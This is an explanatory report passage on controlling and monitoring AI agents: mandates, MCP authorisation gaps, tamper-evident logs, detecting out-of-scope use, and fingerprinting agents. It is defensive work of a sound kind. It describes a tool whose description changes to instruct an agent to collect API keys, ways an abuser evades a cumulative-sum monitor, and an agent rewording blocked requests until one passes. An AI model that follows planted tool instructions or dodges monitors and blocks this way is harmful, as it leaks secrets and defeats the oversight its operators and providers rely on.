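Other limits apply to combinations of actions. Bounded Agents, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records the session, scope and budget so that it can reject forbidden combinations. In the example, it could stop the agent from contacting the outside contractor after it had read customer data on test-b. Its guarantee holds only if the restrictions are adequate and the system decides on requests one at a time. If two helpers asked at the same time, one to read the data and the other to contact the contractor, the system might check each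 request against an empty history and approve both.

However, once the agent has read a customer file, a rule based on the session record blocks every message to the contractor, even a notice that the scans have finished. Tracking the data itself can be more precise. A system called CaMeL separates the planning of a task from the processing of data, records where each value came from and checks the relevant policies at every tool call. Fides labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. With either approach, the company could allow a message built from scan counts and block one that contains a customer's name.

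The same tracking can detect some planted instructions. Suppose the mandate lets the agent send its report to any of ten suppliers, and a page on test-a contains an instruction to choose the ninth. A rule that checks the call's arguments would allow the call, because the ninth supplier is on the list. A system that tracks where the choice came from could block it, because the source was an untrusted page.

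Data tracking has its own drawbacks. If a language model summarizes a customer file and the scan results together, the software can't reliably determine which words came from which source, so to be safe it has to treat the whole summary as confidential. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful.

Both methods also depend on the monitor receiving the relevant events. If its record covers only one session, it would miss an agent that reads the data on Monday and contacts the contractor in a new session on Tuesday. Zhou and Zhang mention GAAP, a system that keeps its history of disclosures across tasks for this reason.

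### Weaknesses in MCP authorisation

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues listed six authorisation weaknesses in MCP. Most concern matters the protocol leaves to whoever builds the agent or the server.

| Weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| An agent that has logged in to a server can use all its tools | Test every call against the mandate |
| A harmless-looking input can make a tool misuse the server's wider privileges | Confine the server to the resources it needs |
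| Breaking into one server gives an attacker the permissions of all its tools | Put sensitive tools on separate servers |
| Each tool keeps its own log | Record every call at one proxy |
| The agent can learn about tools that it shouldn't use | List only the tools in the mandate |
| A call carries no link to the decision that authorised it | Record the mandate with each call |

Other descriptions of the specification mostly support the list. According to Racioppi, MCP covers OAuth for the connection and deliberately leaves further authorisation policy to implementers. Zhou and Zhang also say that the specification authenticates the endpoints and provides only broad scopes. Bühler and colleagues add that it makes the host application responsible for enforcing policy and managing consent.

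The first weakness is a common default that a server's developer can change by checking each call. The sixth is closer to a real omission, because a server can't verify a link that the agent's software has no standard way to send. A proxy can record the link for the company, but an outside service wouldn't receive it. Newer revisions of MCP have added features that Mandato uses, including support for long-running tasks, so a company should compare the list with the revision its own servers follow.

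A tool can also change after the company has approved it. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool whose description changes after its third use to include instructions for the agent to read a configuration file and collect API keys. A mandate that identifies the tool by name would still match. Zhou and Zhang mention a proposal, ETDI, under which providers sign each version of a tool's definition so that changes can be detected.

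### What a decision log proves

Each entry in Racioppi's log contains the time, the call, the mandates that applied, the result of each test and the decision. It also contains a hash that links it to the entry before. If *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the content of entry *i* and H is the hash function, the link is

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∥ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where ∥ means that the software joins the two texts. If somebody later changes the target in entry 40 from the payroll server to test-a, *h*<sub>40</sub> no longer matches, and a corrected *h*<sub>40</sub> would no longer match entry 41.

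The chain alone doesn't stop the operator from altering the log, because the operator can change entry 40 and recompute every later hash. Mandato therefore sends a summary of the log to an outside timestamping service at intervals. An auditor can recompute the summary from the log and compare it with the timestamped version, without trusting the operator.

The log may contain personal data, so Mandato can replace sensitive values with hashes and reveal the originals only if a dispute requires it. The hash should include a random number, since otherwise anyone could hash a short list of likely names until one matched. If the company later decides that a refused action was acceptable, it adds a signed approval to the log and leaves the original entry unchanged.

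The chain and the timestamps together prove that the entries existed in this form when the outside service stamped them, but not that they were true or complete. Suppose the service stamps the log every hour and the agent scans the payroll server at 10:20. At 10:40 the operator deletes the entry and rebuilds the chain, and at 11:00 the service stamps the altered version. Racioppi acknowledges this gap and suggests shorter intervals between stamps or a second party that also signs the entries. The payroll server's own records could also expose the deletion, if the operator can't edit them.

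## Flagging out-of-scope use from content and usage patterns

A company can check its agent's scans against a mandate, but the model's provider usually has no mandate to check against. Even when the API key, model name and Daybreak setting all match its records, the provider has to infer whether the customer is testing its own machine or preparing a break-in from the content and pattern of the requests.

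Suppose OpenAI examines the requests from the project that the scanning agent uses. It might notice any of the following:

| Evidence | What might look wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The project asks for holiday plans | An engineer used the wrong project |
| Requested tools | The software offers the model a new tool for sending bulk email | The company now emails its scan reports |
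| Client data | The requests come from an unfamiliar program | The company updated its software |
| Volume | Requests rise from 300 a day to 30,000 | The company started a larger job |
| Course of the session | Work on test-a turns into questions about another firm's website | The company bought that firm last week |

The customer's software writes the client data and the tool descriptions, so someone who wants to hide abuse can make both look normal. The topic is harder to disguise, because the model can't help much with a problem unless someone describes it.

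The number of requests an account sends distinguishes people from agents fairly well. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. But request volume does little to distinguish a permitted agent from a forbidden one, since both send thousands.

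### Scope and harm

Scope detection separates a permitted class of requests from everything else, while harm detection finds requests that could help someone do damage, whoever sends them. The two often give different results. In a project that the provider approved only for security work, a request for holiday plans is out of scope, but a harm filter would pass it because it is harmless. The same filter might well stop a request for a working exploit against test-b, which looks dangerous but is in scope once the engineer has confirmed the test.

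The training data also differ, because the developer of a harm filter can collect examples of both harmful and harmless requests. For scope detection, a developer can collect plenty of permitted requests, but out-of-scope requests can be anything from recipes and tax questions to attacks nobody has thought of yet. Researchers therefore often treat the problem as out-of-distribution detection, in which software learns what the permitted examples have in common and flags whatever differs from them.

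### A detector trained only on permitted text

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) looks for those common properties inside the language model. The method is meant to help companies route each request to the right specialised agent, but it could also flag requests outside a licence's permitted topics.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which turns the text into long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these numbers as a small set of active features. People can often give a feature a name, such as "financial transactions". The method has four steps:

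1. The software runs a text through the model and averages the features at each layer over the whole text.
2. It discards features that are common in text of every kind and keeps the ten strongest at each layer.
3. Using permitted texts only, it counts how often each feature at one layer occurs together with each feature at the next.
4. For a new text, it works out how unusual these transitions are and averages the result over all the layers.

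Let *C*(*i*, *j*) be the number of permitted texts in which feature *i* is active at one layer and feature *j* at the next, and let *N*(*i*) be the sum of *C*(*i*, *j*) over all *j*. The estimated probability of the transition is

*p*(*j* | *i*) = (*C*(*i*, *j*) + α) / (*N*(*i*) + α*D*),

where *D* is the number of possible features and α is a small constant that prevents an unseen transition from getting a probability of zero. Each transition contributes −log *p*(*j* | *i*) to the average. With natural logarithms, a transition with probability 0.1 contributes 2.3 and one with probability 0.0001 contributes 9.2, so a text full of rare transitions gets a high score.

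Shaheen and Mendelson tested the method on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models. They compared it with a likelihood-ratio test, which requires a second copy of the model trained further on permitted text. If the second copy assigns a new text a much higher probability than the original model does, the text is probably in scope.

The table gives the results for the smaller model. Each figure is the share of permitted texts that the detector flags by mistake when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the out-of-scope texts.

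| Permitted texts | Out-of-scope texts | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 62% | 0.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs on many subjects (MNLI) | 20% | 0.3% |
| One category of news (AGNews, average of four tests) | The other three categories | 37% | 73% |
| Five kinds of request about music, books and films (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 15% | 15% |
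| 150 kinds of everyday request (CLINC150) | Requests of no listed kind | 83% | 56% |

The new method did much better on news categories, where the texts share a style and differ in subject. It did clearly worse when the out-of-scope texts came from a completely different source, though that task might seem easier. A larger model didn't reliably help. With 9 billion parameters, false alarms fell to 48% on CLINC150, below the likelihood ratio's 64%, but rose to 32% on SNIPS, against 9%.

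Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the failure on CLINC150 to features that are too coarse for its narrow categories. Requests that a bank would treat differently can activate much the same features. They consider this a fundamental limitation of the approach.

They also read some of the news articles that the detector got most wrong. When business news was the permitted class, the missed technology articles were mostly about company earnings and markets. These could reasonably have been labeled business, so the labels account for some of the errors.

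Licences often make finer distinctions than either dataset does. A request to find weaknesses in test-b has the same topic as a request to find weaknesses in a rival's server, and the two would probably activate similar features. A detector of this kind might flag holiday plans in a security project, but it is unlikely to flag a change of target.

The method also needs access to the model's internal activations and a trained autoencoder for each layer. OpenAI could in principle build this for GPT-6 Cyber, but a customer using the model through an API could not. A developer who has only examples of permitted use can measure the detector's false alarm rate, but not how much out-of-scope use it catches. Shaheen and Mendelson could set their thresholds at 95% because they had labelled out-of-scope texts to test with.

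### From single turns to whole sessions

The texts in that study were posts, reviews and short requests, whereas an agent's session is a long series of model requests, many of them mostly code and tool output.

Harm filters have a similar gap between tests and use. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) present a small filter for Russian and English that labels one turn of a conversation as safe or unsafe. They compared it with 34 other filters but say they didn't test decisions that depend on a longer dialogue. They tested each model reply on its own, without the question that prompted it. The test also doesn't cover instructions hidden in documents that the filter never receives.

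Results from single turns may not carry over to sessions, because the meaning of a turn can depend on an earlier one. For example, "Now do the same for the second host" is harmless or serious depending on what the agent has just done and who owns the host. An abuser can also split a forbidden job into parts that each look ordinary, such as listing the services on a machine, explaining an error message and tidying up a short program.

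Ordinary security work can cause the opposite error. A scan report on test-a contains the names of attacks and fragments of exploit code because that's what the engineer asked for. A filter trained on short prompts to recognise attacks may flag the report every time the agent's software sends it to the model.

Errors also accumulate. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of 100 requests is

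1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

A rule that stops the session at the first flag would therefore interrupt most long jobs. Repeated attempts also help an abuser. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 15.6% of harmful examples across its tests. If each rewording of a harmful request had an independent 15.6% chance of passing, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of five attempts passed.

In practice the errors are not independent. An agent's software usually resends the conversation so far with each new model request, so one suspicious sentence may set off the filter twenty times, and those twenty flags are hardly more evidence than one.

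Session monitoring tries to judge the requests together. One simple way is the cumulative sum, an old method from factory quality control. Let *s*<sub>*t*</sub> be the suspicion score of the new material in request *t*, and let *d* be an allowance for normal work. The monitor keeps a running total

*C*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *d*)

and flags the session when the total reaches a limit. Suppose the allowance is 0.2, the limit is 1.5 and five requests in a row each score 0.5. A filter that flags only single requests above 0.9 would pass all five. The running total rises by 0.3 each time and reaches the limit at the fifth.

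An abuser who knows the rule can keep the total from rising above 0.3 by sending two harmless requests after each suspicious one, if the harmless ones score zero. Starting a new session has a similar effect when the monitor keeps a separate total for each session. Keeping one total per account catches some of this evasion, but it mixes the work of every engineer and agent that shares the account.

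A language model can also read the whole record of a session and judge it, which handles "the second host" better than adding up scores does. But this costs more to run, and text planted in the record might mislead the monitor just as it misled the agent. The monitor would also still need to be told who owns the second host.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false flags when violations are rare. Suppose a provider receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are out of scope, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 950 requests and wrongly flag 9,990.

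There are 1,000 out-of-scope requests, so the detector flags 950 of them correctly. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted requests, which is 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or 8.7%. If *b* is the share of requests that are out of scope, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The 0.1% share of out-of-scope requests is illustrative, but the true share may well be low. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra in about 0.06% of cases in simulated coding tasks, though that figure reflects one model's conduct rather than how often customers break their licences.

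The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching every out-of-scope request would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. With the 37% false-alarm rate that Shaheen and Mendelson's method had on news categories, about one flag in 390 would be correct.

If a reviewer needed five minutes per flag, the 10,940 flags would take about 912 hours. The provider could instead run a second automatic check on only the flagged requests. Suppose this check catches 90% of the out-of-scope requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones.

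| Checks | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Both, with independent errors | 855 | about 100 | 89.5% |
| Both, if the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 855 | 4,995 | 14.6% |

The two checks together miss 145 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests, whereas the first alone misses 50. In exchange, reviewers have fewer than 1,000 flags to read instead of nearly 11,000.

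The middle row assumes that the checks are independent once we know whether a request is in scope. A permitted request that the first check wrongly flags must be no more likely than any other permitted request to be wrongly flagged by the second. The 90% detection rate needs the same assumption for out-of-scope requests. Two classifiers that both react to the word "exploit" won't meet this assumption, and the last row gives an idea of how much this worsens the results. A check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as a call to the customer or the signed mandate, is closer to independent than a second classifier that reads the same text.

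Grouping the flags by account can help even more. Suppose the million requests come from 1,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and a single account sends all the out-of-scope requests. That account gets about 950 flags, while each of the others gets about ten, so the provider can spot it immediately even though most of the individual flags are wrong. If every account sends one out-of-scope request instead, each gets about eleven flags and grouping doesn't help. Grouping can also single out an honest customer whose normal work resembles abuse, because that customer's false flags all fall on one account.

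### Anthropic's limits on outside agent tools

In a dispute over Anthropic's subscriptions, the requests at issue needn't have been harmful. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price to use its Claude models within certain limits, and many wanted to use their subscriptions with agent tools from other developers, such as OpenCode and OpenClaw. The dispute was about which software, and how much automated work, the price covered.

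In January 2026, Anthropic tightened its technical safeguards against third-party tools that used subscriptions in this way. Thariq Shihipar, who works on its coding tool Claude Code, confirmed the change on X. According to VentureBeat, he said unauthorised tools caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose. He also acknowledged that the company's abuse filters had automatically banned some accounts by mistake, and said it was reversing the bans.

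Outsiders suspected cost was the main reason. VentureBeat quotes a Hacker News user who reckoned that a month of Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices, when the most expensive subscription cost $200. This explanation is plausible, but Shihipar didn't give it.

According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced that subscribers could still use Claude through outside agent tools but would have to pay separately, through the API or a pay-as-you-go system called "extra usage". Anthropic's email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, said the change would start on 4 April, named OpenClaw, and offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party tools within weeks, and that some users' costs could rise as much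 as fiftyfold.

In May, Anthropic announced that it would again support outside tools on paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that from 15 June, individual subscribers would get between $20 and $200 a month, depending on their plan, for automated work at full API prices. Chat and interactive coding would keep their existing limits. An Anthropic developer stressed that the credit cost subscribers nothing extra, but The Decoder countered that it would almost certainly buy less automated work than the subscriptions had allowed.

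The plan didn't take effect. On 15 June, Anthropic announced in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that it had paused the change. Its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents), its non-interactive coding command and third-party apps would continue to draw on subscription limits. Reports from May that describe the separate credits as upcoming are out of date.

In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans without reducing subscription limits. Its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for individual Max subscribers and a shared balance of up to $500 for teams. The credits pay for requests made with an API key and don't cover interactive use of Claude Code.

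By November, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* said that third-party developers may not route requests through subscription credentials on behalf of their users. This is hard to reconcile with the June notice, under which third-party apps still drew on subscriptions. Anthropic may be distinguishing what subscribers may do themselves from what developers may build for them, but it doesn't explain how the two statements fit together. It also reserves the right to enforce its restrictions without notice.

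The same page says that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". That standard has no numerical threshold, so a subscriber whose agent works all night can't calculate whether she has exceeded it, and Anthropic has to judge from usage patterns. Separate API keys avoid much of this difficulty, because the key shows which terms apply to a request before anyone examines its contents.

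### Wrongful flags and appeals

Anthropic later billed some subscribers wrongly because of an error. Shihipar, posting on Hacker News as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and a credit worth a month's subscription. According to other participants in the discussion, the cause was the text "HERMES.md" in a project's version history. Hermes is another agent tool, and the software apparently treated its name as a sign that the subscriber was using it. This was weak evidence for charging someone, because a project can mention a tool for many reasons.

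One participant argued that Anthropic should have refused such requests with an error message instead of silently moving them to another bill. Another suggested that Anthropic might have kept quiet because people would learn from a warning how to avoid detection. Any detector faces this problem, but it doesn't justify an unannounced charge. The provider can tell a customer what happened to her request without revealing which signal caused it.

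Shihipar admitted that Anthropic's support process wasn't set up to pass complex bugs like this one to engineers. An appeal has to reach someone who can change the detector as well as someone who can issue a refund, or the detector will flag the same use again.

OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to contact support if it blocks a clearly defensive request. It asks them to include the exact message, the model, the product, the time, the request ID if they have one, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. The company in the example could add its signed mandate for test-b. This would give the reviewer evidence that the original request lacked, though it wouldn't prove that the company owns the machine.

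An agent running overnight needs a rule for when the provider blocks a request. It should stop the affected step, keep the request ID and report to the engineer. If it keeps rewording the request until one version gets through, it bypasses a correct block as easily as a mistaken one, and it makes an honest customer look like an attacker.

Appeals are also a poor way to measure errors. Suppose one in ten of the 9,990 wrongly flagged requests leads to an appeal. The provider learns of 999 mistakes and might estimate its false-alarm rate at 0.1% when it is 1%. Violations that the detector misses lead to no appeals. To estimate both kinds of error, the provider has to review a random sample of all requests, flagged or not.

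The errors may also fall unevenly. On its developers' own Russian test set, HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean harmless requests but 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Shaheen and Mendelson warn that scope detectors could reject some groups of users or some topics more often than others. They recommend setting thresholds on representative traffic, monitoring errors over time and using human review where the stakes are high.

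For most flags, it makes sense to start with a step the provider can easily undo, such as questioning the customer or delaying one request. An immediate block is easier to defend when the possible harm is severe, for example when a customer suddenly uses a project to request an exploit against a hospital's systems. Closing an account over one automatic flag is hard to defend if 91% of such flags are wrong.

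### Monitoring and zero data retention

Session monitoring and appeals depend on records, which some customers don't want the provider to keep. Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. A security team has good reason to ask for this, because its requests may describe unrepaired flaws, and a provider that stores thousands of such requests becomes an attractive target for thieves.

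OpenAI customers with Daybreak approval don't automatically get zero data retention, or vice versa. A project with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. The name suggests a way to run safety checks without ordinary storage, but OpenAI's customer guidance doesn't explain how it works. Anthropic offers zero data retention for Claude Code, though not to every organisation.

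The conflict is only partial, because a provider can check a request while processing it and then delete the text. An agent's software usually resends the conversation with each request, so the check can also cover earlier turns. It fails when the software shortens the history or when an abuser spreads the work over several sessions.

The provider could also keep numbers instead of text. The cumulative sum needs only one stored number for each session or account, and a volume check needs only a count. These numbers can still reveal, for example, a sudden burst of security work in the week before a company announces a breach. They are also nearly useless for review. If an account's total reaches the limit and the text is gone, a reviewer can't tell whether the detector caught an attack or misread twenty scan reports.

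Retaining only the flagged requests would help the reviewer, but with the detector from the earlier calculation, 91% of the retained text would come from permitted use. A customer who was promised that the provider would retain nothing may not accept that exception.

Alternatively, the customer could keep the full record and disclose the relevant part when the provider flags a session. The provider could store a hash of each request to check later that the customer hasn't altered the text. This would let an honest company clear itself without giving the provider a permanent copy. A dishonest company would probably claim to have lost the record, so the licence would have to state what happens when a record is missing. The provider could reasonably suspend access to a model like GPT-6 Cyber until the customer produced the text, but an honest customer whose disk had failed would also lose access.

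## Recognising agents that present no credentials

A provider knows which account sent a request, but a service often knows much less. Suppose the company in the example also runs a public support site. A visitor opens forty pages in three minutes and fills in two forms, and none of the requests carries a signature, a token or a mandate. Operators can sign their agents' web requests, but many don't, so the site's team has to rely on what the visitor reveals unintentionally.

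The team may want to answer four questions, and evidence that settles one of them usually leaves the others open.

| Question | Evidence that may help | What a correct answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | Timing, mouse movements, connection details | Which agent or model it is |
| Which agent or model is it? | A pattern that matches a known program | Which of the program's users is running it |
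| Who runs it? | A login, or the provider's account records | Whether that person has permission |
| Is it authorised? | The mandate and the site's own rules | Whether a person or an agent made the request |

Suppose the team correctly recognises the visitor as Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser. Anyone can download it, so the operator could be a customer, a competitor or a thief. If the operator is a customer, the team still has to find out whether she is allowed to download what the agent is downloading.

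The team doesn't always need to answer the questions in this order. If the site lets nobody read another customer's records, it can refuse the attempt without knowing who or what made it. Recognising the agent matters more when the rules treat people and agents differently, or when the team wants somebody to stop the agent.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the text of a message, but anyone on the network path can still record the size, direction and time of each packet (the small unit in which networks carry data). Language models produce an answer piece by piece, and many services send each piece as soon as it is ready, so the lengths of the pieces and the pauses between them form a pattern. Agent traffic also has longer pauses while a tool runs and bursts of data when the result arrives.

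A website can also learn about a visitor's software from the greeting that the software sends before encryption begins. The greeting lists the encryption methods the software supports, in order of preference, and the website can turn this list into a short connection fingerprint. Many programs have the same fingerprint because they use the same networking software, so a match narrows down the possibilities without identifying one program.

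Recognising traffic patterns doesn't require an elaborate system. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) re-evaluated encrypted-traffic classification in general and compared a neural model with a simple method that uses only the sizes of twenty packets. The two were about equally accurate even on the data where the neural model did best, and the simple method took three seconds to train.

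A classifier's test accuracy can depend on how researchers divide their recordings between training and testing. If both sets contain recordings of the same prompt, for example, the classifier may recognise the prompt instead of the model that answered it. High accuracy is then weak evidence that the classifier would work on new prompts.

### Telling ten models apart

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic reveals which model is answering. They ran ten open-weight models on their own server and sent each one 60 prompts, 100 times per prompt, which produced 60,000 recordings. Their classifier used only packet sizes, directions and times.

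The classifier's reported balanced accuracy was 97.7%, which is the share of each model's recordings that it recognised, averaged over the ten models. Guessing would give 10%. A more detailed analysis, which used one recording for each pair of model and prompt and tested only on new prompts, gave 95.7%. With twenty models, accuracy fell to 92.2%.

The test included no unseen models. A classifier of this kind always assigns traffic to one of the models it was trained on, so it would label traffic from GPT-6 Cyber as one of the ten open-weight models, with either high or low confidence. The result also doesn't show how well the method would work on commercial services, whose providers run much larger models on shared hardware.

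Two of the ten models share the same underlying network but had different further training, and the classifier separated them almost perfectly. It most often confused two models with different designs. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the pattern identifies the whole deployed system, including the software that sends the answers, rather than the model alone. A provider could therefore change a model's fingerprint by updating its servers, without changing the model.

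Accuracy also fell when conditions differed from those in training. In one set of tests, it dropped from 93.2% to between 69.5% and 88.8% after changes to the prompts' wording or to a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Customers often make such changes for ordinary reasons.

### AgentPrint and agents it has not seen

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system for recognising agents instead of models. AgentPrint observes the encrypted traffic between a user and ChatGPT and tries to identify which custom GPT the user is talking to. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with its own instructions and tools.

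AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction per slice. A neural network then compares the pattern with those of known agents. The researchers trained and tested it on 7,311 recordings of 50 popular GPTs.

They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision *p* (the share of the system's identifications of an agent that are right) with recall *r* (the share of that agent's recordings that the system finds):

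F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

The average score over the 50 agents was 0.866. This includes traffic to other websites, such as when an agent's answer led the user to an outside page. With only the traffic to ChatGPT, the score was 0.824.

The researchers also added 428 recordings from 166 GPTs outside the list, which AgentPrint was supposed to recognise as none of the 50. The score fell only slightly, to 0.848. This is a fairer test than one with only known agents, but known agents still supplied about 17 times as many recordings as the others. More than 750,000 GPTs existed in October 2024, so an observer looking for one rarely used agent would face far more unfamiliar traffic, and false alarms could easily outnumber correct identifications.

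The test was favourable to AgentPrint in other ways. Zhang and colleagues chose GPTs with special abilities, such as creating images or calling outside services, and wrote prompts that would make the agents use those abilities. AgentPrint more often confused agents that mostly produced text, because their traffic looked alike. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time.

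Even correctly identifying an agent doesn't show what it does to a service. ChatGPT's tools run on OpenAI's servers, so an observer near the user sees the conversation's traffic but not the requests those servers send to other services.

### Browser agents as a website sees them

A website can collect more information than a network observer, because it can read the requests it receives and use a script on the page to record clicks, key presses and mouse movements. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a site that combined these records with the timing of requests and the connection fingerprint. They gave six agents the same instructions and ran each one 30 times. For comparison, they also recorded people and three ordinary crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages automatically.

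The agents left different traces. Browser Use described the purpose of 89% of its requests in ways that broke the rules real browsers follow. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had very similar connections and request headers, but differed in their pace and in how they used the mouse and keyboard. AutoGen and Skyvern, two other open-source agents, filled in forms with almost no key presses.

Three of the agents used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, but behaved differently, so the site was evidently recognising the software around the model, at least in part. Identifying an agent as Skyvern therefore does not show which model it is using, and a licence violation could depend on the model.

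The classifier separated the six agents, the people and the crawlers with 100% accuracy when it used all the evidence. After only three requests, its F1 score was just over 60%, so a site that has to decide quickly can't expect the same accuracy.

The 100% figure may overstate accuracy even for complete visits. Thirty correct results for one agent are statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, and all the visits followed the same instructions on one small site. Some of the differences between agents may also come from the computers that ran them. Kang and colleagues found that the order of encryption methods divided the agents into two stable groups, but they think that order probably reflects the host's hardware and setup. If the operator moved an agent to another machine, the site might put it in the wrong group.

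People can resemble agents too. A password manager fills in a form without key presses, and someone with a disability may navigate without a mouse. A site that blocked every visitor with these traits would lock out some of its own customers, so it would do better to check such visitors further.

### Unsanctioned agents on company computers

A company can look for agents on its own computers, where it can see which program opened a connection. Many employees use AI without telling their employer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it.

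Canale and Soulis argue that a program's behaviour isn't enough to identify it as an agent. A coding agent connects to a remote server and runs commands, and so does a program that installs software. They call the installer a "behavioural twin", meaning a program that does the same things as an agent but communicates with a service unrelated to AI. A detector that examines only the structure of programs and connections can't tell the two apart.

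Their Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, therefore tries to identify the remote service as well. It runs every hour and combines several kinds of evidence:

- which programs are connected to a known AI service, using a catalogue with 184 entries for such services;
- whether those programs have also started a command line;
- which of 39 known AI tools the computer has installed or run;
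- whether configuration files list MCP servers or the address of a model.

When the detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice and records that she has acknowledged it. The detector doesn't block anything or read the content of prompts or files.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one computer with 12 agents written for the purpose, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins and found each of the 12 agents in most, and possibly all, of the runs. A scan took about 154 milliseconds.

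Most of its errors depend on timing. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies them from Windows' temporary record of the names that programs have looked up. That record lasts only one to five minutes, after which the same connection is anonymous. An agent that worked intermittently was visible in about one scan in three. If the hourly scans were independent, the chance of finding it at least once in an eight-hour day would be

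1 − (2/3)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 96%.

The calculation doesn't apply to an agent that runs once for a few minutes and then disappears, and the detector can miss such agents. It also misses agents that reach a model through an unlisted intermediary and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. Agents that run in the cloud leave nothing on the laptop to find. Canale and Soulis say that their test is too small to rank detectors, and because they wrote the agents themselves, the results don't show how often a detector would find agents in real offices.

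Agent Detector can detect an agent and identify whose computer it runs on, but this does not show whether the company permits the agent. An engineer's copy of Claude Code may be on the list of approved tools, but it could still scan the payroll server without a mandate.

Canale and Soulis also warn that unapproved software could grow exponentially, because agents write scripts and tools, some of which are agents themselves. In their model, this happens if the new tools multiply faster than the company retires them. They haven't measured either rate, so the model doesn't predict whether this will happen.

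### Tracing an agent with planted markers

An outside service can't inspect the operator's computers, and recognising the model wouldn't identify the operator, because thousands of accounts may use the same model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its tests. The attack was traced to OpenAI's agents only after the two investigations connected.

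Chocron and colleagues propose to link the service's observations to the provider's account records with a marker that the agent reads and passes on to its model. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, manages the search:

1. It places a marker where the agent will read it, for instance an invented reference code such as "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message.
2. It records when the agent read the marker, and sends the marker and a narrow time window to every participating provider.
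3. Each provider searches the model requests it received during that window.
4. A provider that finds a match investigates the account itself or returns the result to the authorised body.

The search needs the cooperation of the providers but not of the operator. Providers must have kept the text of the requests and the account that sent them, so the search would fail for customers with zero data retention unless the provider kept some other searchable trace. It also can't find an agent whose operator runs the model on its own hardware. If nobody can contact the agent directly, the authorised body has to guess what the agent will read next and place the marker there, and the search fails if the guess is wrong.

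An exact code is easy to search for and seldom matches by accident. In Chocron and colleagues' tests with ordinary operators, the search found every code that reached the model. But a code can get lost before it reaches the model if the agent's software summarises a page or transcribes a phone call. For such cases, and for operators who don't want to be found, the researchers use properties of the content, such as its topic, tone or layout, which a small classifier looks for in the provider's logs.

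One property proves very little, since many callers are angry, so the authorised body secretly chooses a combination. Let *K* be the set of *k* chosen properties and *F* the set that the classifier finds in a session. The session matches if

|*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*,

where *m* is the required number of matches. The conversation tests used a list of 30 properties, which contains 142,506 different sets of five.

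| Material | Required matches | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Security agent's sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
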